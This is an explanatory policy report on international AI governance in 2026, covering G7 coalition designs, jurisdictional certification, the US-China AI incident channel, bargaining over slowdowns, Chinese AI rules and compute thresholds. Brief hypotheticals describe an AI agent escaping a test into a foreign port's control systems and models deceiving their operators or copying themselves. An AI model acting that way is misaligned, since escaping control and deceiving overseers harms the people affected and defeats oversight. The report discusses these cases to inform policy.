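Governments responded politely, but nobody made a binding commitment. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead. Trump and his senior officials discussed an American-led effort to coordinate standards, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reported that Macron promised a platform on which a group of democracies would define standards, while Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said Europe and the United States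 had a joint responsibility to lead.

Bitter (2026) reported in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the G7 leaders endorsed shared data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. The leaders also turned to an existing group of cyber experts to increase information sharing about frontier models.

The follow-up has been modest. On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his G7 counterparts about setting up an international safety organisation (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October, and the chair issued a statement on frontier AI. A high-level expert group is one option, according to 春夏冬 (2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). A chair's statement does not need every government's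 formal agreement, so it commits the United States to very little.

Brookings argued that the G7 should accept the executives' offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable. Otherwise, it warned, the companies would get the uniform rules they want, and governments would only appear to supervise them. It cited the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, as a body whose standards have real consequences.

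### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes attaching similar consequences to AI standards through a plan called jurisdictional certification. An International AI Organization would certify countries that enforce minimum safety standards. National regulators would continue to deal with the companies, so a country with frontier laboratories would not have to reveal their secrets to foreign inspectors. Certified countries would ban imports from uncertified countries of products made with AI, and could also refuse to sell them chips. The plan does not require American leadership. But the paper suggests that a small group of countries could start and then expand, and the United States could assemble such a group.

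Suppose Norvia, an imaginary country with one large AI developer, wants a certificate. Its parliament passes a law requiring safety tests and incident reports, and the government creates a regulator with 40 staff. The organisation's auditors visit the regulator, not the developer. They check whether the law meets the minimum standard, whether the staff understand frontier models, and what the regulator did about bad test results. Norvia passes the audit, so its companies can trade AI products freely with other certified countries.

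Three years later, a new government cuts the regulator to five people, hoping that lighter supervision will attract foreign developers. At the next audit, the regulator cannot show that anyone tested the local developer's latest model. The organisation gives Norvia a year to correct this, then withdraws its certificate. Other members stop importing Norvian software and the medical devices that run on it, and chipmakers stop supplying Norvian data centres. The developer has broken no Norvian law but loses most of its foreign customers, so it has a strong reason to lobby for a better regulator.

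The threat works only if Norvia expects to lose more than it gains by cheating. Suppose lax rules bring it $150 million, and losing the certificate would cost it $600 million. The chance of losing the certificate must then be above 150/600, or 25%. If half of its trade continued because some members ignored the ban, the loss would fall to $300 million, and the chance would have to be above 50%.

Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A neighbour that kept buying Norvian software could lose its own certificate. Members would then punish a violator by default unless they organised to avoid it, whereas most agreements require members to organise the punishment.

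The import ban is the weakest part of the design. Customs officers cannot tell whether an engineer used a Norvian model to design a car's brakes. Members could limit the ban to products that contain an uncertified model and to online access to such models, but then a company could privately use a dangerous model to design products and export them. The ban would also have to comply with WTO rules, probably through their exceptions for protecting life and national security.

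Another gap is that the scheme deliberately covers only civilian AI, so a government could keep a risky project out of the audit by placing it under military command. Trager and colleagues expect military arms control to take longer and think civilian rules could serve as a testing ground for it.

### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

The design borrows from organisations that audit governments rather than companies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) reviews how well each country supervises its airlines. It publishes serious failings but leaves the penalties to other governments. In 2015 it announced a significant safety concern about Thailand, and the United States then barred Thai airlines from adding American routes. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the United States kept its restriction until 2025. A country that regained its AI certificate might also have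 to wait for its trade to recover, unless the rules required members to lift their bans.

A shipowner can register a vessel in a country with which it has little connection. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's tonnage. The International Maritime Organization audits governments, but port inspectors provide a tougher check. They can detain an unsafe ship whatever flag it flies, and they apply the main treaties' standards even to ships from countries that never joined. AI regulators could similarly examine any model offered in their country, wherever its developer is registered.

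The Financial Action Task Force is the closest precedent for a coalition that starts small. A few rich countries wrote its rules, and more than 200 jurisdictions now promise to follow them. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" and the most dangerous ones on a "black list". Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Much of this drop comes from banks, which avoid listed countries because they fear fines for handling dirty money. AI companies and their customers have no comparable reason to avoid a badly supervised country unless governments give them one.

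The task force has not treated all weaknesses alike. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States the lowest rating for the transparency of company ownership, but the country stayed off the grey list. An AI organisation could decertify Norvia with little harm to anyone else. To punish the United States, the other members would have to give up American AI, so they would probably look for reasons to avoid punishing it. Trager and colleagues want a board that represents countries with and without frontier developers, along with technical experts and civil society. Such a board might judge the United States fairly, but members would still lose too much by imposing the penalty.

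### Different rules and different experts

A coalition led by the United States would have to accommodate the European Union, which already has binding rules for frontier models. According to Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*, the EU bases its risk thresholds on peer-reviewed science, encourages researchers to publish their methods and wants several independent checks of a company's results. To judge the risk from biological weapons, researchers in the European process start with historical data on such threats and measure how much AI increases an attacker's abilities. The United States, by contrast, relies mainly on standards from companies and industry groups.

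This difference would matter once the coalition had to agree on a test. If CAISI used classified information to test whether a model could help make a pathogen, it might be able to share only the result, so European officials could not check the method. If European officials published their own test, developers could train models to pass it, and attackers might learn which steps matter most. Security-cleared scientists from several countries could review the American test, but it would still get much less scrutiny than if it were published.

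American politics has made cooperation more awkward. In 2025, NIST told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. The fund still thinks Europeans have more opportunities than they realise. It advises them to talk about catastrophic risk or cybersecurity instead of AI safety, and to work with officials in California and New York as well as Washington. Working with the states could help with incident reports, which both will collect, but not with chips or classified tests, which the federal government controls.

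The designers say members do not need identical rules. Amodei asks for compatible ones, and OpenAI would let each government decide what to put into law. This works when one rule is simply stricter than the other, but less well when governments disagree about whether a finished model is safe enough to release. A model that the EU had blocked could still be on sale in New York, where attackers could use it against European targets.

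### Whether allies can rely on Washington

Allies came to the G7 in Evian with a new reason to doubt American leadership. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline five days earlier had barred all non-Americans from using them, even inside the United States. Carney said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". Canada had already announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies.

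Euronews (2026) reported that the EU accepted the need to address serious risks but thought the measures should not discriminate against trusted partners. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported that Macron explored ways in Evian to deploy advanced models abroad through such partners.

A country can accept American leadership on standards and still build its own models, and Bitter thinks the other G7 members intend to do both. Having their own models would make them less vulnerable to a sudden order from Washington. It would also make access to American models a weaker incentive to follow the coalition's rules.

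Arthur Mensch, who heads the French developer Mistral, told POLITICO that owning and enforcing standards is a way to become "unassailable" in other countries. Mensch has an interest in raising this concern because Mistral competes with the American laboratories. But the concern applies to OpenAI's September plan, because CAISI and industry bodies would run the drafting.

OpenAI says the standards should not favour particular companies, countries or business models, and that the drafters should consult developers of both open and closed models. Voting rules would reassure allies more than these principles. For example, the coalition could require a majority of its non-American members to approve each standard.

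Amodei proposes offering allies shared chips and full control over their own affairs. They might still ask what would happen if a president stopped sharing the chips. The United States could promise 90 days' notice before cutting off a member, except in an emergency that other members confirmed. The current administration would probably resist such a limit, but without one, an ally would have to trust every future president to keep sharing.

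### Free riders and companies that move

A free rider benefits from an agreement without sharing its burdens. If coalition members prevent their models from helping hackers, people elsewhere also face fewer attacks, whatever their own governments do. To discourage free riding, Altman's July design would reserve technology for participants, and Amodei's would deny chips to outsiders. Neither design can keep a country from using models that anyone can download. The best of these are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models, so a government that lost access to American models would still have a usable alternative.

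Most countries have no frontier developer and little to regulate, so admitting them would put little burden on the coalition. Trager and colleagues propose making it easy for them to join. The international organisation could monitor companies on behalf of governments that asked for help, and it or another body could share safe AI technology with them.

A developer might also move to a country with looser rules, but under certification this would rarely pay. A company with $20 billion in revenue, $15 billion of it from certified countries, would risk that $15 billion to avoid perhaps $100 million in compliance costs. Under OpenAI's September plan, the company could move and still sell everywhere except where governments had put the standards into law.

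Few frontier developers are likely to move their headquarters, because they depend on scarce staff, huge data centres and friendly investors. A company might more easily keep its headquarters where they are and do its riskiest training in a partner country with weak supervision. A coalition that shared chips freely would make this easier unless it also checked how each member supervised its data centres.

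### Whether a bloc would speed up the race

PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) described the coalition proposed in Evian as "a kind of NATO for AI" and observed that national security had displaced safety as the main concern. After the lunch, Victor Riparbelli, chief executive of the British company Synthesia, said the G7 countries and their allies had to band together to win the AI race. Quartz (2026) reported that, on the same day, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for a global AI cooperation organisation open to all countries.

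Critics fear that such a bloc would speed up the AI race rather than calm it, since Beijing might cut corners to catch up, as Brundage and Werner warned. The bloc might also find it harder to restrain its own developers, because members that had joined to stay ahead of China would be reluctant to accept a rule that slowed them down.

Amodei replies that any country could join once it met the standards, and that democracies would be in a stronger position to contain those that refused. The first point offers little to Beijing, because the Communist Party would have to change how it governs before China could meet the condition on repression. The second point depends on whether Chinese leaders would give up after falling behind or race harder. Amodei's later essays partly address this by also proposing to try coordinating with China directly.

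Lehane's May proposal avoids the problem by leaving room for China, although a body that included both China and the United States would take longer to agree on anything demanding. Trager and colleagues leave military AI out of their proposal, which makes it easier for rivals to join. They also think a small group could encourage a wider agreement, since its members would have an alternative if the wider talks failed.

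The United States and its allies could also keep safety standards separate from chip policy. If the coalition only shared tests and incident reports, China would have less reason to fear it and could adopt some of the same methods without joining. But the coalition would have nothing to withhold from a country that ignored its standards. Amodei's design gives the coalition a great deal to withhold, but it is also the most likely to alarm China. OpenAI's September plan is the least threatening and the easiest to ignore.

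### The designs compared

| Design | Who may join | What members must do | What members gain | What outsiders lose | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amodei's coalition, June 2026** | Democracies first, then others that meet its standards | Adopt compatible safety rules, deny chips to adversaries, reject AI-powered repression | Chips, shared defence, faster access to AI's benefits | Advanced chips and chip-making equipment | Sovereign members, with no voting rule |
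| **OpenAI's global body, May 2026** | Countries around the world, possibly including China | Not specified | Safer and more resilient systems | Not specified | A body led by the United States |
| **Altman's forum, July 2026** | Countries and companies that follow the rules | Follow the accepted standards | Access to the technology | That access | A US-led forum of governments, experts and others |
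| **OpenAI's standards plan, September 2026** | Countries with safety institutes | Nothing binding | Common measurements and classes of incident | Nothing | CAISI, other institutes and industry bodies write the standards; each government decides whether to adopt them |
| **Macron's G7 platform, June 2026** | A group of democracies | Help define standards | A say in the standards | Nothing so far | The participating governments |
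| **Jurisdictional certification, 2023** | Any country that passes the audit | Enforce minimum standards and restrict trade with uncertified countries | Free trade in AI products and chips, help with monitoring | Sales of AI products to members, and possibly chips | An international organisation with a mixed board |

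## Reaching agreement with China

A coalition of allies would leave out China, the only rival whose companies build models nearly as capable as the best American ones. By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other about serious incidents, but they had not agreed on a safety standard, a common test or any limit on development.

### From Geneva to the Washington summit

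American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, but neither could check that the other was keeping it.

Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, but the two governments did not announce an AI channel until September. The weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led trade talks in New York. Officials there also discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

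The AI channel therefore began as one item in a trade negotiation. This helped because Bessent and He already met regularly and could speak for their leaders. But it means either government could hold up AI talks to win concessions on tariffs.

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. At the White House he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. On the last day of the visit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. A few hours later the White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's version, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026),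 followed the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted the two governments' sentences on AI together, and they are nearly identical. The differences are these:

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
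| **Purpose of the channel** | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| **Terminology** | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | Uses "AI" and mentions no such agreement |

The difference in names could matter because most researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people. An official who understood the term that way might think that a rogue agent built on an ordinary commercial model did not qualify for a warning. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) that neither government had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain.

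### Whether the hotline works

China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In early October, Trump turned down calls for wider cooperation with China on safety, but work on the AI incident channel continued. On 10 November, Bessent told a gala in New York that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. Two days later, the same outlet's *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* described the channel as still in development. The governments also planned to exchange best practices for testing.

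Neither government is known to have opened the channel since then. Accounts of the leaders' meeting on 19 November do not mention the channel or whether the dialogue session due that month took place.

A working hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American developer's agent escapes from a test and gets into the control systems of a Chinese port. Engineers in Shanghai see what looks like an attack from American servers. On a quick call, they could learn that it was an accident and reach people who can shut the agent down. But Beijing might not believe the caller, since a government that had ordered the attack would also have reason to call it an accident. The title of Kelly and colleagues' paper recommends "a habit of talking" before the first crisis. Regular exchanges about minor incidents would give each side some basis for judging a warning about a major one.

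The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. China has been less reliable about crisis calls. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. But the Chinese account of the September summit includes a promise that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

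Washington also has to know about an incident before it can warn anyone. No federal law would require the developer in this example to report the escape, and California's law did not cover the similar Hugging Face breach in July. A domestic reporting duty would give American officials information to pass on through the hotline, which is a practical reason to start with national rules.

### What the Shenzhen meeting added

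Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This would go well beyond the nuclear commitment made in Lima. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but did not describe them. According to RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency, Trump said that he and Xi would work out joint safety measures.

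China's account is more cautious. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quoted neither the military commitment nor the guardrails. It reported Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. He may well have agreed to more in private. But if China later put an AI system in charge of a military operation, American officials would have no Chinese text to cite, whereas they have one for the Lima commitment.

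Trump and Xi also disagreed in public. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that chips and export controls remained in dispute. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are expected to deal with tariffs.

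### Why a deal to slow down is so hard

Unlike a hotline, an agreement to slow AI development might cause the United States or China to lose its place in the AI race. Each government may care more about keeping its place than about the safety both countries would gain.

The political scientist Joseph Grieco described this problem in a 1988 article, *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*. He argued that governments consider both whether an agreement makes them better off and whether it helps the other side more, because the other side might later use the advantage against them. Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that such worries matter much less when many countries are involved, since a country can offset a loss to one partner with gains over others. He agreed that they are most serious between two countries, and frontier AI comes close to that case.

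The obvious terms for a slowdown would each favour one side. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead. If both countries halved their speed, Chinese developers would need 16 months to reach the present American level, so China would be agreeing to stay behind for longer. If both accepted a fixed ceiling at the present American level, Chinese developers would catch up in eight months and the United States would lose its lead.

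A compromise might hold American developers at the ceiling for three months and then let them continue. Chinese developers would close three months of the eight-month gap, and the United States would keep a five-month lead. Whether both governments would accept this depends on what they expect to happen without a deal.

Suppose the United States expects to keep its whole lead without a deal, while China expects to narrow it by six months. Each country values the extra safety from a deal at 10 points and each month of relative position at 2 points. The United States would then give up at most 10/2 = 5 months of its lead. China would want to gain at least 6 − 5 = 1 month, because the safety benefit makes up for the other five. Both would accept a deal that reduces the lead by between one and five months, so the three-month ceiling would work.

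If both governments came to see AI as the key to military power and valued each month at 4 points, the United States would give up at most 2.5 months and China would insist on at least 3.5. No deal would be possible, even though both would be safer with one.

More generally, let S be the value each country puts on the added safety, w the value it puts on a month of relative position, and e the number of months China expects to gain without a deal. The United States accepts a loss of up to S/w months, and China demands a gain of at least e − S/w. Both countries can accept the same deal only if e ≤ 2S/w.

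Much of the difficulty in reaching a deal comes from the two governments' very different forecasts of how far China will catch up. If both expected China to close six months of the American lead without a deal, a deal that let it close six months would leave neither in a weaker position, and both would gain the safety. Bessent said in November that China's own chips were "probably many years behind", but its best models are only some months behind the best American ones.

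According to the formula, a negotiator could make a deal easier by getting both governments to take the dangers more seriously, by reducing their worry about who is ahead, or by reducing China's hope of catching up without a deal. The main American proposals each do one or more of these things, but some also work against another.

### Keeping export controls while talking

Amodei favors continuing to limit China's access to advanced chips while seeking its cooperation. In his September essay, he wrote that slowing development worldwide "will require cooperation with China" (Associated Press, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, ABC News, 2026). In the example, these limits reduce the number of months China can expect to gain on its own. They also give American developers time to work on safety if China refuses to cooperate.

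Statements by Chinese executives suggest that the controls have had an effect. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, was more confident. He told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that Huawei's chips were a generation behind American ones, but that engineers could make up for this by linking many chips together. Ren had a reason to sound confident, because Huawei sells the chips meant to replace Nvidia's.

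China's government objects to combining controls with cooperation. The Foreign Ministry responded to Amodei's essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times called his plan a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Chinese officials have also accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a monopoly. On this view, a country trying to hold China back cannot also expect China to trust its safety proposals.

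China has been more flexible in practice than these statements suggest. On the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Xi still met Trump three days later and called for closer coordination on AI safety. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing in September that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing. China also uses export controls itself, and in 2025 it restricted sales of the rare earth metals that American manufacturers need.

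The more serious objection is that China gets nothing for agreeing to slow down if the controls will stay whatever it does. The controls also encourage China to become independent of American chips, and once it does, the controls will no longer work. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip that China may buy with a licence, because China is trying to build its own supply. China was pursuing chip independence long before the controls began, and its domestic chips are still worse, as a defender of Amodei's plan could reply. But this means the controls will be useful as a bargaining tool only for a limited time. If Washington ever intends to offer China some relief in exchange for a deal, the offer will be worth more now than after Huawei has caught up.

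### Threatening to slow China down

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" China's progress to bring about a mutual agreement. The restrictions would then give China a reason to sign, whereas Amodei would use them to protect the American lead during the talks.

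The threat could make a deal possible where none was before. In the harder version of the example, each month was worth 4 points and China expected to gain six months without a deal. Suppose a credible threat to cut off chips and remote computing reduced that expectation to three months. China would then accept a deal that gained it as little as 0.5 months, and the United States would still give up as many as 2.5 months of its lead. But China still wouldn't sign a deal that preserved the whole American lead.

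The threat could also backfire. If it persuaded Chinese leaders that the United States meant to dominate them, and American leaders responded in kind, each side might come to value a month of relative position at 8 points. The United States would then give up at most 1.25 months while China demanded 1.75, so the two sides would again be unable to reach a deal.

China can also make threats. When it tightened controls on rare earths in October 2025, American carmakers and arms manufacturers faced shortages, and within weeks the two governments agreed to a truce. If the United States threatened to throttle China's AI industry, China could bring those controls back. American officials would then have to decide how much damage to American industry they would accept for a pacing agreement. The present administration does not want such an agreement, so it has little reason to risk that damage.

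Washington would also have to convince Beijing that it would lift the restrictions if China complied. American chip policy does not inspire much confidence. The Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably fear that Congress or the next president would bring back the restrictions after China had slowed down. The two sides could exchange concessions in small steps, so that neither would lose much if the other stopped.

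### Beginning with narrow dangers

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, proposed a more modest start two weeks before the September summit. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that the two governments find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. The think tank hoped this would create room to keep AI under human control despite the competition. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible but was not needed yet, and that Trump and Xi could simply acknowledge that AI was dangerous to both countries.

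Relative position matters much less for this kind of cooperation, because neither country gains on the other by preventing terrorists from making a pathogen. Shared research could also make a larger deal possible later. If Chinese and American scientists ran the same experiment and both saw a model deceive its operators, both governments might value safety more.

There is a precedent in nuclear weapons. In the 1960s, American officials let the Soviet Union learn the idea behind the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead, because an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. They could share the idea without revealing how American weapons worked.

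AI safety research is hard to separate from other AI research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful as a product and as a weapon. The United States already accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, so its officials would probably suspect Chinese researchers of seeking capabilities as well as safety. The two countries could begin by sharing findings that do little to improve a model, such as descriptions of past incidents and the warning signs that came before them.

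The strongest objection is that small agreements may never lead to large ones. A hotline and a few workshops would let both governments claim progress while their developers kept racing. Events since September have followed the think tank's path fairly closely, with a dialogue, an incident channel and a statement about military decisions, but neither government has moved towards a limit on development. This approach is much too slow for someone who shares Amodei's sense of urgency, but it is the only one that has so far produced anything both governments were willing to sign.

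### Changing how Americans talk about the race

Brundage and Werner's *America First Meets Safety First* advised against giving Beijing the impression that American AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on power. Chinese leaders who believed this would see second place in AI as a danger to their own survival, and hardly any safety benefit could persuade them to accept it. The United States could easily change its language without lifting any chip restrictions.

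Amodei's writing shows the difficulty. In the same essay he asked China to cooperate and called it "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities". China as it is now governed could not meet his coalition's condition on repression. Amodei holds these views sincerely, and many Americans would object if their government stopped criticising Chinese surveillance to get a safety deal. Trump says that the nation that leads in AI "wins", but he rarely presents the contest as one between democracy and dictatorship, which may make him easier for Xi to deal with.

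Beijing will also judge the United States by its actions. If American diplomats spoke respectfully of the Party while the Commerce Department added new restrictions, Chinese officials would probably give more weight to the restrictions. Better language can keep suspicion from growing, but it will do little about suspicion with a material cause, such as those restrictions.

### China's own rules

China regulated generative AI earlier than the United States did. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. By March 2025, regulators had registered 346 such services.

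A technical document of February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, sets out how to do the assessment. A developer needs at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of these. The second requirement stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything.

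Unlike American federal law, these rules require a company to reach a pass mark on a test before launch. But they mostly test for political and social content. The 2024 document tells developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of them. The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public, so they would not cover an unreleased model that escaped from a test.

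China has dealt with severe risks mainly through guidance and promises. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. They promised to test their models for dangers and to be more open about safety, but did not name a level of risk at which they would stop. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework that does set such limits, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that developers should not cross. A government-backed framework published that September covers loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons but, like the other two documents, is not binding.

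Reporting rules are stricter in China than in the United States. Since November 2025, Chinese companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour if the incident affects critical infrastructure. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials in Beijing would probably know the same day. If the same thing happened in the United States, the developer might take days to report it under state law, and officials in Washington would then depend on the state to tell them.

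### Whether China could also start at home

China could also move from national rules to an international agreement, in some ways more easily than the United States. Its regulators could add a test of whether models help with biological weapons to the existing assessment without waiting for a legislature. The government could amend the Interim Measures to extend registration to unreleased models. China's leaders also face no equivalent of the 34 American senators who can block a treaty.

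But China can drop rules as easily as it can make them. In the United States, a developer can challenge an agency in court, and journalists can report that a regulator has stopped enforcing a law. Foreigners have few ways to learn whether a Chinese regulator has quietly excused a favoured company. A new Chinese rule would therefore reassure Washington less than an equally strict American law would reassure Beijing, unless China let outsiders see some of the results.

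China's open-weight models are a further difficulty. Anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it to answer questions it refused in the official test. A domestic rule based on refusals would therefore do little to protect people in other countries, and a stricter rule against publishing dangerous models would conflict with China's strategy of spreading cheap models worldwide. American pressure for the stricter rule would also look self-serving, since it would remove the main competition to closed American models.

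China has little reason to copy an American standard because it already has more binding rules than the United States. A Chinese official could argue with some justification that China has completed the national stage for registration and reporting and is waiting for the United States. But China has not completed that stage for the severe risks that worry Amodei, where both countries rely mostly on voluntary promises.

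The two governments could fill that gap in parallel. Each could require its own developers to report within 72 hours when an agent escapes its controls, whether or not the model is on sale. They could use the hotline for cases that affect the other country. Neither would have to accept the other's law or give up its position in the AI race. China could extend duties it already imposes. The United States would need Congress to pass something like the reporting section of the FRONTIER Act, with wording that clearly covers harm abroad.

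## Setting thresholds and checking compliance across borders

If governments agreed that the most capable AI models must meet a safety standard, officials would still have to work out which models those are, how to measure what they can do, and how to tell whether a developer in another country is complying.

### How to count training computation

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the proposed FRONTIER Act all use a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Researchers usually estimate the total with a rule of thumb that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

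training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in its training text. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but well below the American threshold of 10^26. To reach the American threshold with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

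Outsiders often get estimates of training computation wrong. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and an estimate based on all its parameters would be 18 times too high. Developers of closed models rarely publish any of these figures.

The formula also leaves out much of what happens after the first stage of training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model makes many attempts at a task and the software reinforces the successful ones. Both state laws count the computation this takes. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 adds the computation for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification to that of the original training run. The RAISE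 text published by the New York State Senate has the same list. Neither list mentions the computation used to generate artificial training text, which the EU's AI Act does count. A company that used a large model to write most of a smaller model's training text could therefore report very different totals in California and Europe.

### Why the threshold is slipping

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Counting later fine-tuning would not bring these models above the threshold, since *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relayed a clarification that the figure already includes reinforcement learning. Another user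 replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26 operations.

Anthropic would still be covered if it has trained one model above the threshold, because the New York text defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. But some duties, such as California's report on each new release, apply only to individual frontier models. If a Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations deceived its developers, Anthropic might not have to disclose it.

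Distillation opens another gap, because a developer can train a small model on a large one's answers and give it many of the same abilities with much less computation. The original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model, but Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amended act dropped this provision to match California's law.

More models are likely to cross the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Both forecasts rely on public estimates of training computation, which Kaplan says have typically been too high for Claude models, so the real numbers may be lower.

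A fixed threshold can miss some leading models while it covers many ordinary ones. Suppose better methods make training six times more efficient each year. An ability that took 10^26 operations to train in December 2026 would take 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after that, which is below even the European threshold. Companies with the largest data centres would still use 10^26 operations or more, because the extra computation would give them a better model.

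### Other ways to decide who is covered

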